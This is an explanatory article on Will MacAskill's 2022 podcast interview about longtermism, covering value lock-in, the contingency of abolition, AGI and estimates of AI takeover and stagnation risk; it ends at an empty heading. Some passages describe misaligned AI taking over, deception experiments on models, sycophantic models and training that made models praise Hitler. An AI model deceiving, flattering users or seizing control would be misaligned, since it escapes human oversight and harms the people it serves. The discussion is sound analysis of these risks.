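# Will MacAskill on What We Owe the Future: 80,000 Hours Podcast #136 (2022)

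## The interview and its case for longtermism

Episode 136 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview with the Scottish philosopher Will MacAskill about his book *What We Owe the Future*. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which careers do the most good, released it on 15 August 2022, the day before the book came out in the United States. Both are about longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a project and community devoted to using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and acting on them.

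Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, conducts the interview. MacAskill was at the time an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford, director of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and an adviser to the Future Fund, a new grant-maker. He had also cofounded 80,000 Hours and sat on its board, which Wiblin mentions in his introduction. Wiblin raises objections, some of them hard, but he shares MacAskill's outlook and makes several of the arguments for it himself. According to his website, MacAskill left Oxford in 2024 and now works at Forethought, a research group he cofounded, on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people.

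The episode's listing, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022), gives chapter times for the 174-minute recording. The first hour covers the definition of longtermism, the argument for it, what its supporters do in practice, MacAskill's conversion to it and the objections he takes most seriously. MacAskill and his interviewer then compare preventing extinction with improving the future's quality, and discuss whether humanity's values will converge and whether the future is likely to be good. They discuss further objections from 1:47 and economic stagnation from 2:19. The last 15 minutes cover practical suggestions, MacAskill's donations and extinct giant animals.

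### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord described to MacAskill his plan for Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate to effective charities. MacAskill asked how the plan might be fundamentally mistaken. Ord replied that perhaps the effort should go to existential risks rather than global health, meaning risks of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill thought this "totally crackpot". It took him three to six months to stop thinking so and some years to agree. In 2017 he decided to make it his main work.

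Some of his doubts were philosophical. He took existential risk to mean only extinction. From a long-term perspective, extinction is a disaster only if it is a loss when possible people never exist, and if the future would be worth having. Even if both were true, faster economic growth might have done more for later generations than direct work to prevent extinction.

MacAskill also had a practical doubt. He attended five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and judged that one more person in the room would achieve little, while Giving What We Can was making visible progress. He told 80,000 Hours that he still thinks this was correct, although he had badly underestimated how far the ideas would spread. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that came out of those seminars, sold 200,000 copies, far more than the one or two thousand MacAskill would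 have guessed.

MacAskill stopped seeing economic growth as a rival priority because growth must level off at some point, so speeding it up brings the plateau forward a little and leaves the rest of history unchanged. His practical doubt faded as fundable projects emerged in the field, such as far-ultraviolet lamps that might sterilise the air in a room, screening of wastewater for new viruses, and experiments on whether machine-learning models behave deceptively. In 2017, a couple of people he respected gave even odds of human-level AI within five years, which pushed him to look into their arguments. He did not believe them, but he kept reading and eventually wrote a book. He noted in the interview that the five years had passed.

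### The three premises

MacAskill's argument has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to their lives. MacAskill writes in the book that these premises are simple and not especially controversial, but that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Plant quotes this remark in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*.

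To support the first premise, MacAskill asks listeners to imagine dropping some glass on a hiking trail, knowing that someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years. The victim may not exist yet, but that is no reason to leave the glass there. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* credit the example to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Because the harm is certain and picking up the glass takes a minute, the example isolates the effect of time. It supports the claim that a harm still matters when it happens in the future, but it doesn't settle how much a living person should give up for a future one. MacAskill agrees that people alive today deserve some extra weight, because we have special relationships with them and they have given us benefits that we should repay.

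He calls the premise common sense. But in an earlier episode of the podcast, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that far more people than he expected were willing to deny it. He had been testing the book's argument on a speaking tour and collecting feedback forms. The most common objection was probably that future generations do not matter, or "why should I care?" About half of the listeners who had known little about the ideas beforehand rated the talk convincing. Some scholars deny the premise less directly, by discounting future welfare. MacAskill describes the jurist Richard Posner as discounting it by around 2 percent a year. At that rate, a death three hundred years from now counts for roughly one four-hundredth of a death today, and the far future has almost no weight.

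The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave us 700,000. If the population stays at today's size and people live for 80 years, there will be 700,000 ÷ 80 = 8,750 future people for each person now alive. MacAskill gives a lower figure in the interview, "about 1,000". He doesn't explain it there, but in a note to *What We Owe The Future* he imagines a population a tenth of today's size lasting for a million years. That is 775 trillion years of life, or 9.7 trillion lives of 80 years, about 1,250 for each living person. The philosopher Kieran Setiya makes the same assumption and rounds to a thousand in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his essay on the book, which The Daily Eudemon reposted.

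The ratio depends on how long humanity is assumed to last. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), estimate that a typical mammal species in our position would last just over 200,000 more years, which gives a ratio of 2,500 to one. If people last as long as the Earth stays habitable, which MacAskill conservatively puts at 500 million years, the ratio exceeds six million to one. He gives some probability to extinction within our lifetimes, and his claim is about the average over all the possibilities rather than a forecast. In the same way, a 10 percent chance of living another hundred years adds ten years to a person's life expectancy. The conclusion does not depend on which figure is used. Even if each future person counted for a tenth as much as a present one, 8,750 future people would still outweigh one present person by 875 to one.

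But such ratios apply only to actions with lasting effects. On the same assumptions, an action whose effects die out after a century reaches 1.25 future people for each living person and doesn't affect the other 8,749 or so. Most of the difficulty in longtermism is therefore in the third premise, although it looks like the most modest.

### Longtermism and strong longtermism

MacAskill distinguishes longtermism from strong longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *the* most important moral priority. Wiblin asks why he defends only the weaker claim, since the huge numbers involved seem to imply the stronger one.

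His first answer is that the difference has no practical effect yet. He says society spends perhaps 0.1 percent of its resources on the long term, and he would be very happy if that rose to 1 percent. He thinks we can decide later whether the right share is 1 percent or 50 percent. He later admits that he "picked this number out of the air". This hardly weakens his argument, which requires only that present spending is small, but it means the figure can't be cited as a measurement. His second answer is that he is very sure the long-term future belongs among society's priorities but much less sure that it comes first, so he is less happy to defend the stronger claim in public.

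This is more guarded than his academic work. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues for the strong view by name, and so does *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021), which claims that in many situations the long-run effects of our actions are their most important feature. In January 2020 he told Wiblin and Harris that the planned book would argue for the "overwhelming importance" of future generations, and that the speaking tour was teaching him which claims he believed firmly enough to make to a room full of people. The strong view was apparently not one of those claims. A note in *What We Owe The Future* says that the book does not defend the idea that duties to future people trump every other reason for acting, and refers readers to an appendix on strong longtermism.

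### Survival and trajectory change

MacAskill describes two ways to have a lasting effect. One is to make sure that civilisation survives, by preventing extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers. The other is trajectory change, a lasting change in how good or bad civilisation is while it survives. Unlike extinction, which is permanent, a change in quality needs a mechanism to make it last. The mechanism that concerns him most is value lock-in, an event that makes one system of values persist for an extremely long time. He had looked for technologies that become fixed in the same way and found "approximately zero" plausible cases. He rejected even the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, because the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout is better came from its inventor. He also counts a takeover by misaligned AI as trajectory change, even if it kills every human, because the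 machines would build their own civilisation and it would matter what that civilisation was like.

The two routes need different moral premises. Preventing extinction saves the people alive at the time, and MacAskill thinks that this alone would justify much more spending than we see now. It also lets later generations exist, but it does not make their lives better than they would have been. To count their existence as a gain, one must believe that something is lost when a happy life never begins. This is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and who they should be.

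MacAskill argues for that claim by starting with the opposite case, in which you could create a person who would live for ten years in extreme torment and then die. You clearly ought not to, because the life would be so bad for the person living it. If the badness of a life counts against creating it, he asks, why should the goodness of a life not count in favour? To make this goodness easier to feel, he suggests recalling your best day and imagining a life in which every day is like that.

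The argument makes it harder to accept the first half and reject the second, but it does not refute that position. Its defenders can answer that the tormented child will exist and have a complaint against whoever created it, whereas if the happy child is never created, no one exists to have a complaint. MacAskill grants that population ethics is among the hardest parts of moral philosophy and leaves the more technical arguments to a chapter of the book.

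He also says that the issue is "essentially irrelevant" to longtermism as a whole, since trajectory change improves the lives of people who will exist anyway. That isn't quite right, because any policy big enough to alter civilisation's course will also change who exists. In the 2020 episode, Wiblin and Harris explain that a single drive to the cinema shifts the timing of conceptions across a city, and so changes the identity of practically everyone alive a century or two later. The people in the better future will mostly be different people from those in the worse one, so nobody in particular ends up better off. The case for trajectory change therefore also needs a premise, that it is better for happy people to exist than for miserable people to exist in their place. Far more people will accept that premise than the claim that an empty universe is a loss.

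### Whether the future will be good

Accepting the population ethics gives someone no reason to prevent extinction if the future will contain more bad than good. Wiblin raises this point with MacAskill, who offers two kinds of argument for optimism, one from history and one from theory. MacAskill says at the outset that both are "pretty weak as far as evidence goes".

The historical record is close to useless as a guide. By MacAskill's rough count, fish account for 80 percent of all the years that vertebrates have lived, amphibians and reptiles for nearly all the rest, and humans for less than a thousandth of one percent. Whether life so far has been good therefore depends mostly on what it is like to be a fish, which he guesses is about neutral. Some theories of population ethics hold that a life adds value only if it is well above neutral, and on those theories the history of life has been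 very bad. When Wiblin presses him, MacAskill tentatively says that life so far has been good.

Data are limited even for living humans. MacAskill cites a survey that asked people in the United States and India whether their lives contain more happiness than suffering. Sixteen percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Indians said more suffering, while about 40 percent of the Americans said more happiness. The samples were not necessarily representative of either country. He gives more weight to the improvement in human lives since the Industrial Revolution. Factory farming has made things far worse for animals, but he expects the distant future to consist mainly of beings who can plan and change their own circumstances.

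The theoretical argument, which MacAskill finds very powerful despite his warning, is that some people pursue what is good for its own sake, but almost nobody pursues what is bad that way. It is believable that humanity could get through its dangers, deliberate for a long time and then set out to build the best world it can. It is very hard to believe that everyone would get together and decide to build the worst. He thinks we may well squander most of what we could achieve, but he expects the squandered futures to be worth about zero, so the few excellent ones raise the average.

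The middle of that range matters more than MacAskill allows. Suppose the best future is worth +100 and has a 10 percent chance, the worst is worth −100 and has a 1 percent chance, and the remaining 89 percent of outcomes are worth zero. The expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, is 10 − 1 = +9. If the middling futures average −10 instead, they subtract 8.9, leaving only +0.1. Suffering on that scale can occur without anyone wanting it. Factory farms, for example, exist because people want cheap meat. MacAskill replies that beings without control over their own lives will be a small minority in the long run, but elsewhere in the interview he says that digital minds will probably become conscious one day, and that AI models are now property and will remain so by default.

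## How moral values could become fixed, and what AGI has to do with it

MacAskill's worry about value lock-in rests on two claims. The first, drawn from history, is that the moral views now dominant depend on events that could have gone otherwise. He calls this the contingency of values. The second is that AGI could soon stop values from changing. The claims seem to conflict, because if values change so easily, later generations can undo whatever we achieve. In the book, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but keeps its shape once it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the contentious claims on which the argument rests.

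### Values that could have gone another way

In an interview earlier in 2022, MacAskill explained contingency to 80,000 Hours with the tune of "Happy Birthday". He thinks it is a dirge, with an interval that nobody can sing. People now sing it in almost every major language, because once it was the standard no rival could take off. Its worldwide use doesn't show that it is the best tune, and he thinks the same can be true of moral agreement. He doesn't expect every value to be contingent. Competition favours looking after children everywhere, because a society that saw no point in it would do badly.

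MacAskill's clearest moral example is diet. Most of the world's vegetarians live in India, where about a third of the population is vegetarian and the practice goes back thousands of years to Vedic teaching. He suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had begun in India instead of Britain, people might now find it unbelievable that any society would confine and raise animals by the billion for food.

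His other examples are values that societies seem to have converged on. Most societies in history have not been monogamous. Monogamy spread because European powers exported it through colonial rule and other countries copied the habits of rich and powerful ones. MacAskill also sees no strong reason why monotheism should have become more popular than polytheism. Wiblin adds that if monotheism had a large natural advantage, Japan, China, India and the Americas would not have gone without it until Europeans forced it on them. He overlooks Islam, which had a large following in India centuries before British rule.

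In these cases, the values of the cultures that gained power prevailed. That may not have been luck, because a culture's values may have helped it win. MacAskill mentions arguments that monogamy makes societies more prosperous, though he finds them far from obvious. Abolition is a better test of the role of luck, because nearly everyone now condemns slavery and the economic incentives favored keeping it.

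### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill got the example from the historian Anton Howes, who advised him on the book. Howes told him that without one campaign, which began mainly among Quakers in Pennsylvania and spread to Britain, abolition might have come decades or centuries later, or never. MacAskill said he found this "wild" at first, but after looking into it he called it a "non-crazy claim". He acknowledged that such a counterfactual has to be judged from a single case.

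The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that slavery helped finance British industry, and that industrialists turned against it once it no longer served their interests. MacAskill says historians have largely abandoned this kind of economic determinism. The slave trade was booming when Britain abolished it in 1807, and he estimates that higher sugar prices cost Britain about 5 percent of its GDP. The New York Review of Books also describes slavery in the Americas as profitable, and cites the historian Seymour Drescher's description of the 1807 abolition as "econocide".

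Machines would not necessarily have made slaves useless either. Farming in the American South was not mechanised until well into the 20th century, and slaves in classical Athens managed businesses. MacAskill also suggests, more speculatively, that technology makes coercion easier, because an owner can track people with anklets and watch them with cameras. He left this point out of the book.

He also points to the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy and a place where the Industrial Revolution could easily have happened. Dutch petitions against slavery got almost no signatures. The Netherlands freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in 1863, thirty years after Britain passed its emancipation act. But by then Britain had spent decades pressing other countries to end the trade, so the Dutch case can't show what would have happened without British abolition.

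MacAskill concludes that we shouldn't be confident that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery. He suggests 50/50 odds as one reasonable view, and allows that someone might think a ban less likely.

Much of the research behind this comes from Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he rejects both economic determinism and the idea that abolition grew out of middle-class humanitarianism. He connects abolition to British anxieties about empire at the time of the American Revolution. In an 80,000 Hours interview a few months after MacAskill's, Brown said that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without an antislavery movement, but that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely" given the world of the 18th. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.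 Earlier critics had attacked particular practices, but no one had organised to end slavery everywhere. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans.

According to Brown, the American Revolution permanently made slavery a political question. Britain had no slave law at home, so most Britons could oppose slavery without giving anything up, and doing so became a sign of national virtue. A few people, above all Thomas Clarkson, still had to turn that sentiment into a campaign. Brown thinks the start of the movement was the unlikely part. Once it existed, it kept up the pressure for nearly fifty years and won when unrelated events brought friendlier politicians to power, first in 1806 and again after the Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote.

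Brown and MacAskill therefore agree on contingency, but HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment and MacAskill that of the activists' choices. If the moment matters most, the same campaigner could have changed history in the 1780s but not in 1740. People who want to improve values now would then need some reason to think they live in a decade like the 1780s, and MacAskill's reason is AGI.

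The main alternative to both accounts is that abolition was part of a wider movement towards liberty and equality. The Nation's *The New World Order* describes how rebels, revolutionaries and abolitionists of the late 18th century challenged slavery together with monarchy, colonialism and war. MacAskill takes this view seriously. If it is right, abolition was likely once liberalism had taken hold, and the remaining question is whether a society needs liberalism to reach modern technology. He guesses that liberalism helps but isn't necessary, and that China or another country would have reached modern technology a little later with very different values. The 50/50 figure depends on this guess, for which he has much less evidence than for his rejection of the economic theory.

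Wiblin asked Brown about a version of the rival view, that countries come to value individual freedom more as they grow richer and better educated. Asked whether he placed any stock in this, Brown told 80,000 Hours "Not at all." The wealthiest nations of 18th-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and so was Rome. He also thinks the trend may partly run in the opposite direction, because the women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery. But he concedes that democratic reform brought in voters who were rich enough to take part in politics but too poor to own slaves, and who had little sympathy for slaveholders' privileges. This is a large concession, since the Reform Act helped bring about emancipation in Britain.

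Hindsight may make the rival view look stronger than it is. The historian Sean Wilentz says the common accounts of American slavery have "an air of inevitability about them", especially when they reach abolition. Brown's historical claim is narrower than MacAskill's. He sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the early 20th century without abolition. He finds it easy to imagine slaves in a modern service economy, but that is speculation, as he would probably admit. There is good evidence that abolition could have come much later, but only weak evidence on whether slavery would have survived to the present.

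### How AGI could stop values from changing

Many things now keep a set of values from lasting. Rulers die and their heirs think differently, soldiers refuse orders, children learn only part of what their parents teach, and rivals invade. AGI could remove all of these obstacles. A regime could hand its affairs to AI systems that share its goals and never age, so it would not need the cooperation of people who might change their minds. With a large enough lead in technology, it would also have no rivals left.

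Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, part of a series on why this century may be the most important in history, calls the series' discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. Lukas Finnveden, who had written a report on lock-in for MacAskill's book, then wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in*, with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It appeared on 8 October 2022, according to Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without error, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

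The first part relies on the error correction that computers already use, which can preserve information far more accurately than any human tradition can. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in any year, and that once a year a system compares all its copies and restores the majority version. A bit with a single copy will probably flip within a couple of thousand years. With eleven copies that fail independently, six must flip in the same year for the error to survive, and the chance of that is about one in two thousand trillion. A file of a billion bits would then suffer a lasting error roughly once in two million years, and a few more copies could make that interval as long as needed.

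People can reinterpret even a perfectly preserved text, as they do with constitutions, so the institution also needs a way to keep its interpretation constant. It could store the AI system that first interpreted its goals, then restart it in its original state to resolve hard cases and to check whether the systems currently in charge had drifted. It would also have to be strong enough to defeat any rebellion or competitor.

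This assumes that AGI is possible and that its makers know how to give it the goals they intend. If they don't, the values that last may be the AI's own, which is why MacAskill counts misaligned takeover as a kind of value change. It also assumes that some government, company or coalition becomes dominant, and that the people in control want their values to be permanent, because a state that sincerely valued open debate could keep revising its aims. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible, so someone can accept all of it and still think that nobody will ever lock in their values.

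The economist Robin Hanson disputes the idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, posted on Overcoming Bias the day the book came out. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable, since cities, firms and nations can live indefinitely and their values still change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but in practice it "rots". Hanson thinks MacAskill's scenario therefore needs one power with stable values to take over the world. The only route he finds plausible in the book is an AI that improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, and he considers that unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

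Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough to fix values. But firms and nations change because new people join them and because they adapt to competitors, and Finnveden and his coauthors describe an institution that would not change in either way. Software rots largely because the systems around it change and its owners want it to do new things. A single institution could also become dominant without a sudden leap in AI, through a slow contest or a treaty among the great powers. Hanson's objection is stronger against MacAskill's sense of urgency. If no one is likely to become dominant soon, we have no special reason to think that this century will determine which values last. And a billion years before the aliens arrive is longer than the 500 million years that MacAskill expects the Earth to stay habitable.

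### If Rome had built AGI

Lock-in could be harmful even if the AI obeyed decent people. MacAskill asks listeners to imagine that second-century Rome is about to develop AGI. A tenth of the population owns slaves, the elite goes to the Colosseum to watch people fight to the death, and Romans find the idea of rights for women ludicrous. He would be "really worried that Nero or Caligula would develop artificial general intelligence" (though both emperors died in the first century). Even if the technology worked perfectly and stayed under human control, it would preserve Roman values.

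Digital minds make this worse, since by default they will remain property even if they become conscious. If a society that saw nothing wrong with slavery locked in its values, most of the beings who ever lived might be slaves, "and not necessarily happy ones". MacAskill thinks our moral views are better than the Romans' but still very far from the best ones. He says a future that locked in today's values would still be good but would lose an enormous amount of what was possible. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, and that we should not lock in present Western values either.

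The same reasoning changes how MacAskill thinks about nuclear war. He points out that a war could destroy most of the world's liberal democracies even without a nuclear winter, whereas longtermists usually ask how likely a nuclear winter is and whether everyone would die. He gives roughly even odds that liberal democracy would predominate again once civilisation had recovered, and he thinks AGI is much more likely to go well if a democracy develops it. Suppose a war carries a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 50 percent risk that authoritarian states will develop AGI when they otherwise would not have. The second risk is worse if authoritarian control reduces the value of the future by more than 2 percent. That threshold is low, but the result depends on a guess about what survivors would build.

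### Reasons to expect better values

MacAskill gives three arguments against his own position. One is that people who think for long enough may be drawn to the moral truth. We expect our descendants in 10,000 years to have excellent chemistry and physics, so we might expect them to have excellent ethics too. If there is no moral truth, one could argue that nothing matters anyway. He acknowledges an intermediate view, that values are subjective but it still matters to us which ones prevail.

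He gives this argument less weight than many longtermists do, partly because of how powerful people behave. He guesses that nobody has ever gained power and immediately hired advisers, including moral philosophers, to try to change their own ideology. To sum up the disagreement, he asked 80,000 Hours in the earlier interview how much it would matter, if AI alignment were solved, whether AGI went to him, Wiblin, Kim Jong-un or Hitler. Someone who expects convergence should say it would matter rather little.

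Another argument is that advanced societies will have all the facts, so nobody could use false beliefs about other beings' intelligence to justify mistreating them. MacAskill thinks this will help only a little, because he believes people usually start from their moral ideals and then find facts to support them. The history of slavery supports his view, since Greeks, Romans and Christians defended the practice in quite different ways.

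His last argument is that groups with different values can trade. One group might plan to create workers to build huge monuments to itself. Altruists could pay the group to make sure the workers are happy, which would cost very little in a rich society. If AI could find every bargain of this kind, each side might get 99 percent of what it wanted. But the workers have no say in the deal and depend on someone else caring about them. Trade also works only if altruists have something to offer, and a single ruler with all the power would have no need to trade.

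MacAskill returned to these arguments in 2025 in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought. He separates the chance that we survive from how good the future will be if we do. If we have an 80 percent chance of survival and the future would achieve a tenth of its potential, the expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction raises that to 10 percent, while making the future as good as it could be raises it to 80. He argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, because one serious moral mistake, such as one about digital minds, could lose most of the value even in a society that is rich and free. He doubts that people will converge on the right moral view. Although he had mentioned trade between groups in 2022 mainly to cheer Wiblin up, in the essays he places more hope in it than in convergence, as long as power stays widely spread and nobody gains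 by making threats.

### The long reflection

MacAskill's remedy is a long reflection, a period of careful, cooperative moral inquiry before humanity makes irreversible choices. In the book he says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before we settle on our values or spread to the stars. It requires a world free from catastrophes and races for control of the future, and leaders who assume they are probably very wrong about morality. He told 80,000 Hours that the process might take only about a decade, because AI could speed up ethical inquiry along with other research.

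Somebody would have to keep the peace during a long reflection. MacAskill writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which we must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in, and he mentions international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that a central power able to enforce a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself become the permanent ruler that MacAskill fears. This objection seems to me stronger than Hanson's objection about immortality, because it uses MacAskill's own premise that people who gain power tend to impose their ideology. Free speech and political experiments, which MacAskill also recommends, carry less of that risk, but they don't stop anyone from racing ahead of the others.

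In the other part of his plan, he would like AI systems that answer questions to arrive before systems that act on their own. His examples of question-answering systems, often called oracles, are Google Maps and GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. His example of systems that act is AIs that play the strategy game StarCraft, which take in an environment and act in pursuit of a goal. Oracles could help people reason about ethics before anything powerful began to change the world.

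Oracles did come first, but agents soon followed. Developers turned language models like GPT-3 into agents by giving them tools and training them to complete tasks, and companies now sell these agents to the public. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we're already making agents", and that they would work over longer and longer periods. Oracles and agents turned out to be largely the same technology, though the plan had assumed that they were separate and that agents could wait.

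### Who decides the character of AI

By 2026 MacAskill was less concerned with whether AI systems have goals than with what kind of character they have. He told 80,000 Hours that designing this character is like choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers of heads of state and the systems that run armies. He repeated someone else's remark that writing a constitution for AI, a document that sets out how it should behave, is like "writing instructions to god". He expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI. A handful of companies now decide how AI will use its discretion, and a few people at each have most of the responsibility. Anthropic and OpenAI had teams working on character, but Google DeepMind did not when he last heard.

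Values could also become locked in without a dictator commanding an army of machines. Early choices about AI may set precedents for the design of much more capable systems, and in the meantime the advice people get from AI will shape their moral views. MacAskill worries about models that flatter users and confirm their existing political and ethical opinions instead of encouraging them to reflect. He considers rarer situations the most serious, where an AI might have to decide what to do in a constitutional crisis, when someone tries to seize power, or when it is instructed to train the next generation of AI.

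MacAskill rejects both a tool that obeys any order and an AI that pursues goals entirely of its own. He would give AI a broad, uncontroversial concern for others, enough to help users think through an ethical dilemma but not to tell them that Kant was right. Wiblin objects that an AI with no vision of the good may be the safest kind, since it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill calls this "a great argument" and adds in support that if developers have given an AI no goals, any sign of scheming is a clear warning.

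But he isn't sure that a model without goals would stay that way. Models learn from text by people who had goals, and they may pick up a random goal if their makers don't give them one. Training also links traits in unexpected ways. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models began to praise Hitler, and MacAskill suspects that training an AI to follow every order could likewise make it resemble the sort of person who would do that. He says only experiments can settle which design is safer.

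## How likely AI takeover and stagnation were thought to be

MacAskill's account of an AI takeover starts with AI automating research. Technological progress is now limited by how many people can do research and how long it takes them. If AI could do the work instead, he told 80,000 Hours in 2022, people now alive might see the equivalent of thousands of years of progress. Much of that research would go into AI itself. The skull limits the size of a human brain, but an AI can run on more computers and better software, so it might go quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it.

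AI systems could then control the future in our place, and the result would depend on their goals. They might be benevolent and build a good society with people. They might instead indefinitely pursue goals that seem arbitrary to us and have no moral value, while humanity has no say. Many researchers dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*, but MacAskill thinks "we should own it", apart from the time travel.

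MacAskill counts AI takeover as trajectory change, so the AI's goals matter to him. Even an AI that filled the world with paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, might make "happy paperclips or unhappy paperclips". Work on takeover can therefore be useful even if takeover still happens. In 2026 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the character that developers give an AI might make its goals less bad even if it ended up misaligned and in charge, although he expects most of the benefit to come when alignment succeeds.

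In the book, MacAskill gives AI takeover about a 3 percent chance this century. He thinks a takeover is equally likely to kill people or only disempower them, so the chance that AI kills us is 1.5 percent. He puts his own chance of dying of cancer at about 20 percent, thirteen times as high. The real gap is wider, because the cancer figure covers only his lifetime and the takeover figure runs to 2100.

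MacAskill gave these numbers in reply to a challenge from Wiblin, that some people put the risk of extinction in their own lifetimes at 10 percent or more and see no need for a philosophy of future generations to justify an emergency response. MacAskill answered that at his odds, reducing AI risk is an extremely good thing to do for the next century's sake, but probably not the very best thing. That answer depends on his 3 percent estimate. If the risk is ten times as high, the argument about future people matters much less to anyone deciding whether to work on AI safety.

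### War between great powers

MacAskill adds in a note in *What We Owe The Future* that most of the risk comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. In the interview he puts the chance of such a war in our lifetimes at 40 percent "or something". He calls this roughly the historical base rate, and says forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, extended to 2100, come to about one in three.

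MacAskill expects peaceful societies to correct their mistakes. Nobody wants to die in a catastrophe, so over the decades societies tend to adopt precautions. This is partly why his estimates of existential risk are lower than Toby Ord's. In wartime, governments do things that harm even themselves. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, employed 60,000 people and was probably terrible for the Soviet Union as well as the world. Wiblin mentions the Manhattan Project physicists, who tested the atomic bomb without being certain it would not ignite the atmosphere. An arms race could push AI developers into similar gambles.

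Suppose a great-power war has a 40 percent chance, and two of MacAskill's three percentage points come from worlds with such a war. The risk of takeover is then 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 percent with a war and 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 percent without one, so preventing war would cut the total risk from 3 percent to 1.7 percent, or by almost half. But the note also includes cold wars. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published a long critique of the book in September 2022, says the remark may be technically true if rivalry between the United States and China counts as a cold war, but misleading about how a takeover would most probably happen.

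### Why growth might fade

The interview's other forecast concerns stagnation, a long period in which technological and economic progress slows to almost nothing. MacAskill's argument for expecting it starts from the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time as a patent clerk. Finding the Higgs boson, a much smaller advance in MacAskill's view, took thousands of people and a collider that cost about $5 billion. By the book's estimate, research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or declined a little, so a given amount of effort now adds at most a five-hundredth as much to growth as it did then.

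Growth continued because the number of researchers rose fast enough to compensate. The world's population grew by about seven billion in two centuries, and a larger share of people went into research. Neither trend can last, because demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent.

Semi-endogenous growth theory, which MacAskill calls the leading model of long-run growth, predicts that with a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps advancing but its growth rate falls towards zero. In a simplified version, the researchers add 2 units a year to a technology level of 100, so technology grows by 2 percent. Fifty years later the level is 200, and the same 2 units are growth of 1 percent. After another hundred years the level is 400 and growth is half a percent. As MacAskill understands the standard models,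 we have about another century's worth of progress at today's rate before growth slows like this.

A century or two of stagnation would matter to a longtermist if it came at a bad time. Humanity might get stuck in what Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", able to engineer deadly viruses but not yet able to defend against them. MacAskill supposes a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, which comes to 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years.

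The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the stall lasts. In one scenario from the book, there is a 90 percent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years, which makes the expected length 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years. Using that average overstates the risk, because humanity can go extinct only once. At 0.1 percent a year, two centuries carry an 18 percent risk and ten thousand years make extinction practically certain, so the overall risk is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 100, or about 26 percent. A single stall of 1,180 years would carry a 69 percent risk. Even the lower figure, multiplied by a one in three chance of stagnation, gives almost 9 percent, three times MacAskill's estimate for AI takeover. But the 0.1 percent was only an illustration, and a different rate would change these extinction risks.

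He also worries about what kind of society would restart growth centuries later. If liberal democracy is fragile, that society might have worse values than ours, though it could also have better ones, and he takes no side in the book.

In the interview, MacAskill says he put the chance of stagnation at one in three in the book and that "probably that's a little high now". The main way out of stagnation is AI that does research, since it would remove the limit on the number of researchers. Other remedies are slower. He suggests searching the world for talented people whom poverty keeps out of research, as football clubs scout for players. Raising birth rates is very hard. Hungary spent 5 percent of GDP on incentives, and he thinks its fertility rate rose from 1.5 to 1.7 children per woman. The risk of stagnation is one reason to want faster AI progress, although in 2022 he didn't know whether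 speeding it up would be good overall.

### Lifland's critique

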